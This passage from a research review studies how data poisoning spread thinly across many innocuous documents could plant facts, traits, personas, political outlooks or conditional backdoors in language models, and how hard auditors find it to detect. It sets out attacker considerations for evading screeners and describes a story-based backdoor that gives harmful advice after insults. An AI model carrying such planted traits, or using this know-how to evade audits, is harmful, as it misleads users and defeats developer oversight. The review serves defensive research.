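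Mixing web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened this lean considerably when there were a tenth as many web documents, and almost removed it when there were twice as many. Two of the three models still learned most of the false facts, while the third lost more of them. A model can therefore learn planted content without leaning toward it on every text. In a web-scale corpus, a vector that is always active would be a poor way to predict a few scattered documents, but one that acts only at a particular name remains plausible.

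### Traits carried by number sequences

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output that is unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, have it write sequences of numbers, filter out anything that refers to cats, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with steering vectors. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it prefer cats too, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of its trait-aligned behaviour.

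The same account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues made a vector for each of 16 animals and measured how strongly it changed the original model's stated preference. Students tended to learn to love the animals whose vectors were effective. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect. Students even learned random vectors from their teachers, but gained no recognisable trait from them. This again suggests that a vector matters only if it connects with something the model already represents.

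Subliminal learning is a different attack from distributed poisoning. The number sequences that pass on a teacher model's preference for cats contain no evidence about cats that a reader could piece together, and the effect mainly occurs when student and teacher start from the same model. An attacker writing web pages to poison a future model has no such teacher. Subliminal learning also failed in language models when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, or used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimizer, which scales each weight's updates separately.

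Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a known vector and measured how closely a student model recovered it. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a few hundred number sequences were enough for near-perfect recovery. When it learned only from the tokens the teacher happened to produce, as in ordinary text, recovery was still well short of that after tens of thousands of sequences. The small dataset contained the information, but random variation in the tokens obscured it.

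In their approximation, the first training step moves the student toward *F*Δ, where Δ is the teacher's vector and *F* measures how strongly each direction affects the numbers. The student therefore picks up little of any part of Δ that barely affects the numbers, even if that part matters a great deal for cats. Further steps correct this: after *k* steps at learning rate η, the student has recovered a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k* of the component along a direction whose strength in *F* is λ. But those steps also amplify the noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent tokens. The student can therefore recover more of Δ from more text, but not from more passes over the same text. A poisoner's documents would likewise supply only tokens, though Chen and colleagues did not test documents whose meaning carries the hint.

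### Why training finds the general solution

Huang and colleagues used a one-layer model to show mathematically why a model might learn the rule shared across its training documents, even though it could also fit the data by memorising each document separately. The one-layer model's predictions depend on the product of two matrices. The researchers trained one version with two separate matrices and another with a single matrix in place of the product. The data again gave every person's city but only some people's languages. Both versions could represent the same solutions and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices worked out the missing languages.

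Many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent tends toward the smallest. With a single matrix, that is the solution with the lowest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Minimizing this norm sets to zero every entry that the data do not require, including those that would link the remaining people to a language. With two matrices, the smallest solution is the one whose product has the lowest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is low when a few shared patterns account for most of the product, so reusing the pattern that joins Paris to French gives a lower nuclear norm than storing each person separately.

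For the version with two matrices, the researchers proved that the correct answer for a person whose language is missing scores higher than any wrong one by at least min(√(*m*₁/*m*₂), 1). For each rule, *m*₁ is the number of people whose language is given in the data, and *m*₂ is the number whose language is missing. The experiment used *m*₁ = 1 and *m*₂ = 3, which guarantees a margin of about 0.58, compared with 1 for the training examples. The guaranteed margin stays above zero however few complete examples there are, which might explain why the full-size models learned arbitrary rules so quickly. The proof covers a very simple model trained on perfectly regular data.

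Researchers have also looked for narrow solutions in real models by studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that fitted the training data as well with less spread of the bad behaviour.

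The order of training may also matter. According to *Feature Resemblance* (2026), another theoretical study, a model that first learns that two things are similar, and then learns an attribute of one, can extend the attribute to the other. If it learns these facts in the reverse order, it may fit the same data without generalising. An outside attacker cannot control the order in which a developer's model reads the fragments.

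### Personas and pretraining

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the hypothesis for personas by intervening during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on openly bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training cut this to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

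The model trained without these directions also failed to pick up the narrow bad advice, so removing them may have stopped it from learning the advice rather than from generalizing it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as response length, and that evidence for a stable internal signature is limited.

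Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four domains. This shifted the model's probabilities toward misaligned answers somewhat more than the separate domains could account for, but the answers it wrote were not reliably worse.

All of these experiments fine-tuned existing models or trained very small ones. Only Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed a full pretraining run, using 17 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For each version, they compared the model's activations when writing in and out of character to get a steering vector for the persona. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for an evil character reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the vector for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could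 still steer the finished assistant.

A common persona is therefore available for training to activate during almost all of pretraining, as the hypothesis requires. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues planted nothing in the corpus, so it remains unknown whether scattered hints could make a model adopt one of these personas by default.

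## How little each document needs to reveal

An attacker who splits a message into fragments wants each fragment to reveal as little as possible. Basic probability theory gives the lower limit on how much each fragment can reveal, and shows how many fragments the attacker needs as each one reveals less.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that a latent fact *z* is either *a* or *b*. A document *d* is evidence about *z* if it is more likely to occur under one value than under the other. Its likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

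Λ(*d*) = P(*d* | *z* = *b*) / P(*d* | *z* = *a*)

A ratio of 2 means that the document is twice as likely if *z* is *b*, so a reader who sees it should double the odds on *b*. If the documents are independent of each other once *z* is fixed, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

log Λ(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) = log Λ(*d*₁) + … + log Λ(*d*ₙ)

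Many hints that are each too weak to notice can add up to near certainty, as long as they favour the same answer on average. Alan Turing and Irving John Good added up weak evidence in this way at Bletchley Park in 1940 to work out the daily settings of the German navy's Enigma machine. They measured evidence in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. One deciban turns even odds into about 5 to 4, and Good thought that people could hardly judge their own beliefs more finely than that.

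The coin flips in *Connecting the Dots* are much weaker evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7, or 0.58 decibans in favour of 80%, and tails has a ratio of 0.2/0.3, or 1.76 decibans against it. If the true bias is 80%, each flip adds on average only 0.11 decibans in its favour. If the two biases are equally likely beforehand, the best guess after one flip is 80% for heads and 70% for tails, which is right with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3, or 55%.

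With *n* flips, the guesser can count the heads. The expected count is 0.7*n* for one coin and 0.8*n* for the other, with standard deviations of √(0.21*n*) and √(0.16*n*). A normally distributed count falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time, and equally often that far above it. To keep the error at 10% for both coins, the guesser needs a cut-off that is 1.28 standard deviations from each expected count. The two expected counts must therefore be far enough apart:

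0.1*n* = 1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) × √*n*

*n* = (1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

An exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips, or 200 for an error of 5%.

Making each hint a tenth as strong takes roughly a hundred times as many documents. If the choice is between 70% and 71%, the best guesser is right 50.5% of the time after one flip, and the same formula gives about 13,600 flips. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 94,000 pages to get 122 fragments into a corpus, and more than 10 million to get 13,600.

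An unlikely message needs less extra evidence than one might expect. If a reader initially considers the truth a thousand times less likely than the alternative, overcoming that takes another 30 decibans of evidence, or about 270 more flips of the 80% coin.

These figures are minimums for an ideal reader, and real models may need far more. In the coin experiment, the models trained on each coin's 1,500 documents four times. The gap may be larger for the hidden cities. A person with a map could use distances to three well-chosen places to locate a city to within a few hundred kilometres, even with the errors the researchers added, but the models trained on 5,045 items per city.

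### Fragments that reveal nothing alone

If the poisoned documents are independent, each one that helps a model infer the latent fact must contain some evidence about it. A document that is equally likely whatever the latent fact is has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any number of such documents would leave the odds unchanged for every possible learner. The evidence need not make any single document look odd, because it may lie only in how often each kind of document occurs.

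This limit need not hold when documents depend on each other. Suppose the secret is yes or no. The attacker flips a fair coin and writes the result in one document. In a second document, the attacker writes the same result if the secret is yes and the opposite result if it is no. Each document has a 50% chance of containing "heads" whatever the secret is, so its likelihood ratio on its own is 1. Someone who has both documents can learn the secret by checking whether the results match.

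This is a simple case of secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. In a threshold scheme, any *t* of the *n* shares are enough to recover the secret, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. For *t* = 2, the secret could be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, with each share giving one point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. The attacker could also spread a yes-or-no secret over many coin results by making it depend on whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Anyone missing even one result would then learn nothing about the secret from the others.

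A screener who read documents one at a time could never catch such a secret, but a language model would probably not learn it either. Each training step moves the model's weights by the average of the gradients of a small batch of documents. A document's gradient is the change in the weights that would make that document more likely. If the distribution of each document on its own doesn't depend on the secret, then neither does the distribution of its gradient, so the expected step is the same for every secret. The secret can still affect the random variation between steps, or later steps once the model has memorised some of the shares, but the model would learn much less directly from these effects.

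Parity is hard to learn by gradient-based training even when every example contains evidence. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a small neural network on strings of *d* random bits to predict whether a hidden subset of positions contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each example rules out half of the possible subsets, so the right one can be found with a little algebra from not many more than *d* examples. The network was large enough to represent the answer, but as *d* grew, it learned less in a fixed number of steps, and at around *d* = 30 it did no better than guessing.

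This is difficult because a guess that includes all but one of the right positions agrees with the truth on exactly half of all strings, the same as a completely wrong guess. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever subset is correct. The part that depends on the subset has a variance of at most *G*²/2^*d*, where *G* measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. Each extra bit halves this bound, so at 30 bits it is about *G*² divided by a billion. The result holds for any network architecture.

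That proof concerns a subset chosen at random. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, showed that networks with one hidden layer also fail on any fixed subset above a certain size when trained by gradient descent with added noise. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that a network trained on small batches can learn parities if someone sets its initial weights carefully, which an outside attacker cannot do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that intermediate labels help greatly on a related task with images. An attacker could similarly add documents that reveal parts of the secret, but those documents would then contain evidence on their own.

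Some documents in the Parity Learning task in *Connecting the Dots* gave a variable's value directly, because repeated variables cancel out. If the three lengths of sum were equally common, about 6% of the documents did this. The task also had only eight hidden bits, so there were just 256 possible answers. GPT-3.5's success on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could recover a secret that no document reveals alone.

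### What an auditor would need to know

A model can infer a latent fact only from its training documents and background knowledge. An ideal auditor with the same documents and knowledge could add up the same log ratios and reach the same conclusion, as long as the auditor knew which documents to consider and which question to ask about them. An attacker would be relying on the auditor not knowing these things.

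Testing for many possible messages does not require much more evidence than testing for one. Suppose the auditor tests for each message on a list of a million. A false alarm rate of 10% would produce 100,000 false alarms, so the auditor needs a rate closer to one in a million. For the coins, this raises the number of flips from 121 to about 720 if the auditor still accepts a 10% chance of missing a real bias. The difficulty is writing a list that includes the right message.

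A bias can be much harder to detect when an auditor doesn't know which documents to consider. If 122 flips of an 80% coin were mixed, without labels, into a million flips of 70% coins, they would produce only about 12 more heads than 122 flips of a 70% coin. The total would be roughly 700,000 heads, and would vary by about 460 through chance alone. In the experiment, every document named its coin, so an auditor could have found the relevant flips by searching for the name. An attacker could leave out such names, but this would probably also make the message harder for the model to learn. The models in *Connecting the Dots* did poorly on Mixture of Functions, the one task without such names.

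In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used log ratios to select training data for real language models. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, which gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They then chose a behaviour, such as replying in Spanish, and scored each example by how much an instruction to behave that way would raise a model's log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Most examples were unrelated to the behaviour but still slightly favoured or opposed it. A model fine-tuned on the highest-scoring examples, without the instruction, replied in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked when the scoring model and the fine-tuned model came from different families.

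Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes that share this work's title, warn that inspecting single examples can be misleading. But an auditor who suspected the behaviour could calculate the same scores and see that the selected examples had an unusually high average. An auditor without a suspicion could search for an instruction that would explain the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes such a search, which recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait. Its tests included sets of 25,000 preference pairs, selected from 740,000 to make a model sycophantic or misaligned. In these tests, the selected data was already separated from everything else, and a real auditor would find that separation the hardest step.

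Human experts can fail even with that advantage. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically produced thousands of datasets, each with about 150 mostly ordinary-looking questions and answers, that gave a fine-tuned model some unexpected behaviour. They showed some of these datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. When any behaviour the dataset caused counted as correct, the researchers scored 63% and a version of GPT-5.6 scored 86% on the same datasets. Guessing would score 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

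Ye and colleagues made these datasets hard on purpose by searching for ones that would fool auditors. Unlike a timetable that reveals a town's location, the datasets may not contain enough for even a careful reader to deduce the behaviour. An auditor may also need to know how a model responds to the data. For 72% of the datasets, the effect was the same on all five of the other models the researchers tried.

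### Learning a target that is absent from the corpus

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed a method they call indirect data poisoning to help a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. They made secret pairs of prompts and responses from random tokens, kept both out of the corpus, and added other texts designed to make a model learn the pairs. They then pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or fewer than 500,000 of the 10 billion used for the largest model.

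The method works because the gradients of separate documents add up. If a set of texts together pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would, the model learns the secret even if it never appears in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues used a computer search to find such texts.

Given the secret prompts, the largest model ranked many of the right response tokens among its most likely continuations. The probability that a clean model would do as well by chance is about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the poisoned model had learned something about the secrets, but not that it would usually write out the responses. The poison had no significant effect on benchmark scores. Putting the secret directly in the corpus still worked better than the indirect method.

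The poisoned texts look nothing like natural prose. One includes "fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative East vs Adam", and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The researchers also inserted the same texts repeatedly, and deduplication could remove some of the copies. To make the texts, an attacker needs the developer's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and a similar trained model. The experiments stopped after pretraining, so they don't show whether the secrets would survive post-training. The secrets were also strings of random tokens, which are much simpler than a persona or an allegiance.

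Optimised text can be readable. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training one particular model on the paraphrases would have a chosen effect on it. After GPT-2, a small, old model, had trained on about 98,000 of them, the changes to one corner of a weight matrix formed a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller experiment that drew the number 67 in the weights, the texts looked like normal paraphrases. But optimised paraphrases made up all the data in this stage of training, and the target was a pattern in the weights rather than a behaviour. Ye and colleagues adapted the technique to produce behaviours, again using only optimised text. Bouaziz and colleagues needed only a tiny share of the corpus, but their texts were gibberish.

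## Which traits and personas models pick up from indirect evidence

Unlike a hidden city or a biased coin, a persona can affect how a model treats its users. To plant one, an attacker would need the model to infer a trait from its training data and then show that trait in its own answers. Researchers have tried this with targets ranging from a dislike of spreadsheets to a political outlook. In most of their experiments, a careful reader could have learned much of the message from a single document, which makes the model's task easier than if the poison were spread thinly across many documents.

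### Preferences

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one set, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets and liked giving emotional support. For example, when a colleague asks Reese about a spreadsheet, Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke, but Reese still gives good advice. A second set reversed the preferences, and a third gave no sign of any. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers dropped any story that either model flagged as stating the preference outright.

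The researchers then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. After the neutral stories, it chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time. That share rose to 66% after stories whose helpers liked spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories whose helpers disliked them. The helpers never said which task they preferred, so the model could not have copied their words. The liking also carried over to logic puzzles, which did not appear in the stories, but the dislike barely carried over.

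Although no story stated the preference, an attentive reader could have inferred it from one or two of them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adopt an unstated trait, but not that it can infer one by combining hints that are each too weak to reveal it.

Data poisoning may instill shallow preferences more easily than the deeper values behind them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) used examples in which a deep value always coincided with a shallow preference, then separated the two to test which one models followed. All the models tended to follow the shallow preference. The perfect overlap was artificial, and the researchers call it a worst case. Still, an attacker who hinted at thrift through many texts about patched coats might produce a model that prefers old coats but isn't thrifty in other ways.

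### Traits

Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models to always choose the risky option. The training examples displayed this trait but did not name it, yet in some circumstances the models could then describe themselves as risky.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far openly displayed traits spread to other subjects. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each trained model, they compared how often the trait appeared on the training topic, *p*_in, with how often it appeared on another topic, *p*_out. The results lay close to a line:

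Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of topics but surprisingly little on the model. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy (median *R*² 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). Sycophancy was about as common on new topics as on the training topic, while unsafe advice spread less.

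Ordinary settings such as weight decay reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, so a developer could not use them to contain hinted traits if those traits spread in the same way. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice even when the model had learned the advice equally well, but it made little difference to sycophancy.

### Political outlook

Political views look like a promising target because they correlate with tastes in sport and music, which a screener would have no reason to object to. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different results.

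Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about a hundred short exchanges, each asking for its favourite sports team. In one dataset, the answers were teams from the American South, such as Clemson football, and in the other they were teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and preregistered nine questions to test this. Each asked for a rating from 0 to 9 on a subject such as immigration or abortion.

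Neither prediction held. Both models moved away from the original model's answers, but in similar ways and with no consistent political lean. For example, both gave more support to the right to bear arms and to abortion. Their answers also varied much more. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a 1, it sometimes defended the rating and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9. The coastal model's explanations were more often incoherent, and one about abortion mentioned taco ingredients.

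Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoids, or may have become less coherent. Training another model on preferences with no regional slant would have helped test these explanations. In any case, the similarity between the two models is good evidence that they had not inferred a regional political identity.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) did find the kind of shift Terry had looked for. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to 200 economics questions, with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. The answers named no parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. They then asked the fine-tuned models about other subjects, including criminal justice and holiday plans, and had a model score each answer from 0 (right) to 1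 (left). On average, the right-leaning economics data moved these answers 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them 0.168 to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

A screener looking for economic bias could have found it in any one of those answers. Other datasets were harder to object to. Fifty answers about workplace problems, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model 0.152 to the left. A hundred answers about music moved it right when they favoured country and left when they favoured pop, indie and hip-hop, though neither version mentioned policy. Rewriting the economics and music answers in a standard chatbot tone weakened the effect, so some of the evidence must be in their tone.

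Part of the shift may not reflect an inferred outlook. Training on answers meant to be balanced also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The right-leaning economics data made it more willing to give extreme answers on both the right and the left, raising its extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones. It also made the model more likely to choose starboard over port, which looks more like word association than ideology. The effect was smaller on Gemma 3, where the same data moved answers 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

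The music data is most similar to Terry's because both consist of about a hundred expressions of taste. The two experiments differ in the model used, in how closely the tastes correlate with politics, and in how much each answer reveals. A few sentences about a favourite song contain clues in their vocabulary and tone as well as in the choice of song, whereas a team name is a single clue. If that explains the difference in results, an attacker who reduces each fragment to one clue may lose the effect. Neither Graham and colleagues nor Terry varied these factors one at a time, so other explanations remain possible.

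### Whole personas

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for these shifts. To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people in it would say and do, so it learns in pretraining to imitate many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and training on it makes the assistant more like the characters who would have given the answer in the example.

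For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The names do not mention a date or the number of states, but a nineteenth-century writer is the most familiar kind of person who would use them consistently. The bird lists are therefore closer to a distributed persona than the economics answers are.

Models can infer a persona from even less evidence when all of it is in the prompt. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, researchers showed models a persona's answers to a series of nonsensical questions, each with two possible answers. Only the answers differed between personas, so each answer gave at most one bit of information. The models still inferred something about the persona and used it when answering questions about safety. This may not carry over to training, where the model never sees the answers side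 by side.

Imran and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then put sample replies in the prompt. Without any sample replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, one of these chatbots, 49% of the time. With one or more sample replies in German, it did so at least 84% of the time, and the next most common name came up in less than 1% of answers. The models were better at describing the behaviour in the samples than at naming the chatbot, so linking the behaviour to a name seems to have been part of the difficulty.

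GPT-4o was trained in stages on Axolotl's habit of using words that begin with vowels. Such words made up half of its replies after four rounds if it had already learned the descriptions, and after seven if it had not. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds. By the sixth, although it behaved more like Axolotl, it used the name less often than before the first round, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions.

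Imran and colleagues suggest two ways in which GPT-4o could have identified Pangolin. It might first have worked out a description of the behaviour and then recalled which chatbot fitted it. Alternatively, training might have linked the name and the description so closely that anything suggesting one also produced the other. In the second case, the model should do poorly when asked which chatbot had not written the replies, but the researchers did not test this.

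### Whose traits a model adopts

*Story Imprinting* also examined which characters influence a model most. In one experiment, half of the 8,000 stories featured a helpful character and half a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped. After training, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When told to be dismissive, the model showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters', so it had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

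Small details about a character can also affect whether a model adopts the character's habits. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, which appeared on items such as mugs and sweatshirts, and then filled in either a prestigious university, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted a habit 49.6% of the time when the characters with that habit were linked to the prestigious universities, and 21.7% of the time when they were linked to the others.

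The next experiment used opinions in place of habits. Some characters in the training stories argued for putting future generations first, and others for helping people alive today. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when the characters from elite universities did, 21.1% when those characters favoured people alive today, and 27.5% when universities were assigned at random. In a second test, where the model chose between charities, training on any of the stories changed its answers considerably, and linking elite universities to future generations made little further difference.

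This may be the study's most worrying experiment for poisoning. Each story argued openly for one view, but every dataset contained both, and a reader would have to compare many stories to notice that one view always came with a better-known sweatshirt. But the sweatshirts and mugs appeared five to eight times per story, which is very unnatural.

The researchers think their results complicate Marks and colleagues' account, because third-person stories about people are not direct evidence about an AI assistant, and a helpful person who brings up bees when told not to do something is not a familiar character. The researchers suggest instead that the model treats a conversation as similar to a story if the speaker has so far behaved like the person in the story, and then continues the conversation the way the story continued.

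### Behaviour that depends on a condition

*Story Imprinting* used the same kind of stories to plant a backdoor in GPT-4.1. In 100 of 6,000 stories, a helper gives good advice until the other character becomes insulting, then switches to subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the remaining stories, the other character stays polite and the advice stays good.

The researchers tested the trained model with an automated evaluator that played a user seeking advice in twelve new situations, such as a problem with home wiring. When the user stayed polite, the model never gave harmful advice. When the user turned rude halfway through, it did so in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the polite stories. Kimi-K2.6 followed the same pattern, though it sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without the backdoor, apparently because it interpreted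 the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice.

The 100 stories made up 1.7% of the training data, which is realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset but far more than an outsider could expect to reach in pretraining. The stories also showed the insult and the bad advice together, so someone who read one closely could have found the poison. A search for text about AI models would have missed it because all the characters were human. This experiment is evidence about poisons that display a behaviour outright. It leaves open whether a model could infer a condition from fragments.

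### When a behaviour spreads beyond its training context

Behaviour that a model learns in one context can appear in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to be playful when users selected a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward turned out to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had the same habit even though users could never select the Nerdy personality for it.

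To explain when this happens, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under every other persona. Training that changes the default would therefore affect the model under all personas, while training under a persona very different from the default would mostly affect that persona.

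To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and praising wrong answers. Each fine-tuning run used one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. They defined the narrowness of a learned behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Across the 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours tended to be narrower when the training prompt was farther from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

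The researchers then changed the distance directly by using unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. Without the first training step, the cheating rate was 18.5 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, a gap that disappeared when the step was included. Closing the distance made the behaviour generalise more broadly in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour that they tried.

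On this account, an attacker who wants a persona to appear in ordinary conversations would do best with training text in which the model already acts much like its usual self. The affinity for helpful characters in *Story Imprinting* fits this too. Confining a persona to a trigger is harder. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 examples of bad financial advice, each preceded by a trigger such as a particular session number. Depending on the trigger, 57% to 67% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when the trigger was present, and 28% to 49% were misaligned when it was absent. Adding a term to the training objective that kept the model close to its original default behaviour cut the rate without the trigger to below 5%. An outside attacker can't add such a term, but ordinary examples without the trigger can have a similar effect. This may be why the polite stories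 kept the harmful advice confined to rude users.

Web pages do not come with system prompts, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their account applies when a document itself supplies the context. They also warn that distance from the default can be used to rank contexts by how far a behaviour is likely to spread, but not to predict exactly how far.

### What makes a target divisible

These experiments suggest that an attacker can divide a target into harmless documents only if three things are true of it:

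- The model already knows the target, so that training has to select it rather than build it.
- Many independent attributes point to it, so that the evidence keeps adding up.
- Each attribute is common in innocent texts, so that no single document stands out.

Nobody has tested these criteria by varying them separately, but two harmless examples show how they work.

Suppose someone wants a model to speak as a New Zealander. Models know a lot about New Zealand, and many ordinary details point to it. In one text, the speaker spends Christmas at the beach in summer, as many Australians do. In another, the speaker learns to drive on the left. In a third, the speaker practises earthquake drills at school, as children in Japan and California do. Few English speakers outside New Zealand fit all three descriptions.

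A detail that is true of 80% of New Zealanders and 20% of other English speakers has a likelihood ratio of 4. Five independent details like this multiply the odds that someone is a New Zealander by 4⁵, or about a thousand. If one English speaker in a hundred is a New Zealander, the odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour. If one of the five details is Christmas in summer, a further detail about a cold July would add almost nothing, because people who have Christmas in summer usually have winter in July.

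The model might still infer Australia, much as GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul. A more serious problem is tying the details to one speaker. In a fine-tuning dataset of conversations, every answer comes from the assistant, so all the details describe the same character. On the web, a beach Christmas on one page and an earthquake drill on another would normally belong to two different people, so the two details combined would not be evidence about either person. A shared name would connect them, but an auditor could search for it, as with the coins. A shared role might be enough, since the helpers in *Story Imprinting* had different names and the model still adopted what they had in common. However, each of those helpers displayed the whole trait, so the study does not show that a model would combine different details from different characters.

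Suppose the target is the habit of mentioning bees when told not to do something. No familiar character has this habit, so other details about a speaker cannot point to it. A text that contains only the prohibition or only the bees is no evidence of a link between them, while a text that contains both shows the habit openly, and a reader would soon notice the pattern. *Story Imprinting* taught models this habit, but it used 2,000 stories that each showed it in full.

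A condition that belongs to a familiar character should be easier to split across training examples. For example, fiction has many gruff gardeners who become talkative when someone mentions roses, and many details other than roses could suggest such a person. None of these experiments tested this kind of conditional trait, which would resemble a secret loyalty more closely than a fixed accent or a fondness for bees does.

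## Whether an allegiance can be split into harmless fragments

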